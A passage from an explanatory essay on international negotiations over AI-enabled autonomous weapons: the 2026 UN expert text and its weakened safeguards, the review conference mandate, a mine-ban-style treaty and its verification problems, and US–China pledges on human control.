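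On the final day the text became weaker. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), from China's Xinhua news agency, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting. The deleted safeguards included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the human review requirement. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most others brought, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and public statements a week later fit its report. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of last-minute changes from "a few delegations",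 and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. The ICRC had called the deleted requirements on predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

The experts did agree on a definition, after years of failing to. Before they adopted it, the chairman read out the group's understanding of it in a session that the United Nations transcribed. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon sent against a class of targets, within which it chooses what to hit, but not one sent against a group of targets that people have selected themselves, such as a particular formation. Harpy therefore falls within the definition. The Pentagon's glossary makes the same distinction between a tank column and a model of tank, so on this point the American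 approach has become the international one.

States gave their own interpretations of the text before adopting it without a vote that evening. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that "control and human judgment" did not require constant direct control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the definition, has the apt subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" Still, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, despite its omissions.

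### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account by a writer who favours a treaty, follows the proposal through the week:

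1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda.
2. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate" as an alternative.
3. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that was. Later versions offered a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
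4. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn military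 AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

The Swiss view has some merit, because the mandate has changed from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But every important decision is still to be made, and either Russia or the United States can block any of them.

Under the convention's consensus rule, any of the 128 members can block a decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. If at least 86 of them are members, they make up a two-thirds majority, but that is not enough to adopt a decision by consensus. The rule also puts more pressure on supporters of a treaty to compromise. They lose years of work if talks collapse, while governments content with the present law lose little, so supporters make the concessions when time is running out. The text ends up close to what the most reluctant government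 will accept, often in words loose enough for every government to read its own policy into them.

But the consensus rule keeps the countries that build most of these weapons involved in the talks, and a text they have accepted is more likely to affect their designs than one they have voted against. In September, Japan, India, South Korea and South Africa all made versions of this argument for staying within the convention.

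### A treaty modelled on the mine ban

Governments have negotiated outside this forum before. Canada was dissatisfied with the 1996 mines protocol and invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They signed the Ottawa Convention fourteen months later. Løvold argues that states serious about AI weapons must now do the same.

One argument for such a treaty is that its wording could be clear, because governments that want exemptions could not block the text, just as the American request for a Korean exception to the mine ban failed in Oslo. The treaty might also influence countries that don't join. The mine ban may have influenced the United States in this way, though the country also had few reasons to lay minefields in the wars it fought. Members could start with the narrow rule that the ICRC has drafted, against weapons triggered by people. That rule would not cover Phalanx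 or Harpy, and it would cover anti-vehicle mines only if a person can set them off, so navies and air forces would give up very little.

Armies would give up more under a new restriction, because operators in Ukraine use small drones to hunt individual soldiers all day, and a force short of pilots would like software to do some of that work. Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join, and the five countries on Russia's border that left the mine ban would be unlikely to accept a restriction that Russia does not share. India and South Korea also warn that a second forum would produce competing sets of rules.

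Verification is the hardest problem. An inspector can count mines and watch an army blow them up, but whether a drone needs its operator's approval may depend on a line of software that an engineer can change overnight, as the Army could with Spider's override switch. A peacetime demonstration proves only what the drone did that day. To check more, inspectors would need the drone's code and training data, and Turkey has already stated on record that the September text must not require anyone to share these.

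Supporters of a treaty can answer that the Ottawa Convention has no standing inspectorate either, and relies on yearly declarations by its members and on campaigners and journalists who notice violations. But violations are harder to establish with drones, because a mine can be identified by examining it, while a drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person approved its attack. Secure records of each approval would help, provided that somebody other than the accused army could read them. Without such records, a treaty would bind governments that already intended to comply and provide a standard for judging others. This would be useful, especially for exports and police use, but it would not help a defence ministry determine whether an enemy's drones were breaking the rule.

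### American and Chinese statements

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced military AI, have made their main commitments outside the UN talks. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The political statement provides no means of verification, and it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that lead to it.

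Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's written account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", but this referred to AI in general.

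Bessent's version would be a much broader commitment if both governments confirmed it, since it would cover targeting software, drones and air defences as well as nuclear weapons. It would also be easy to satisfy, because a person is "involved" even when an officer switches Patriot to automatic or a commander approves a target in nine seconds. The sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which few people can take, and both governments published it.
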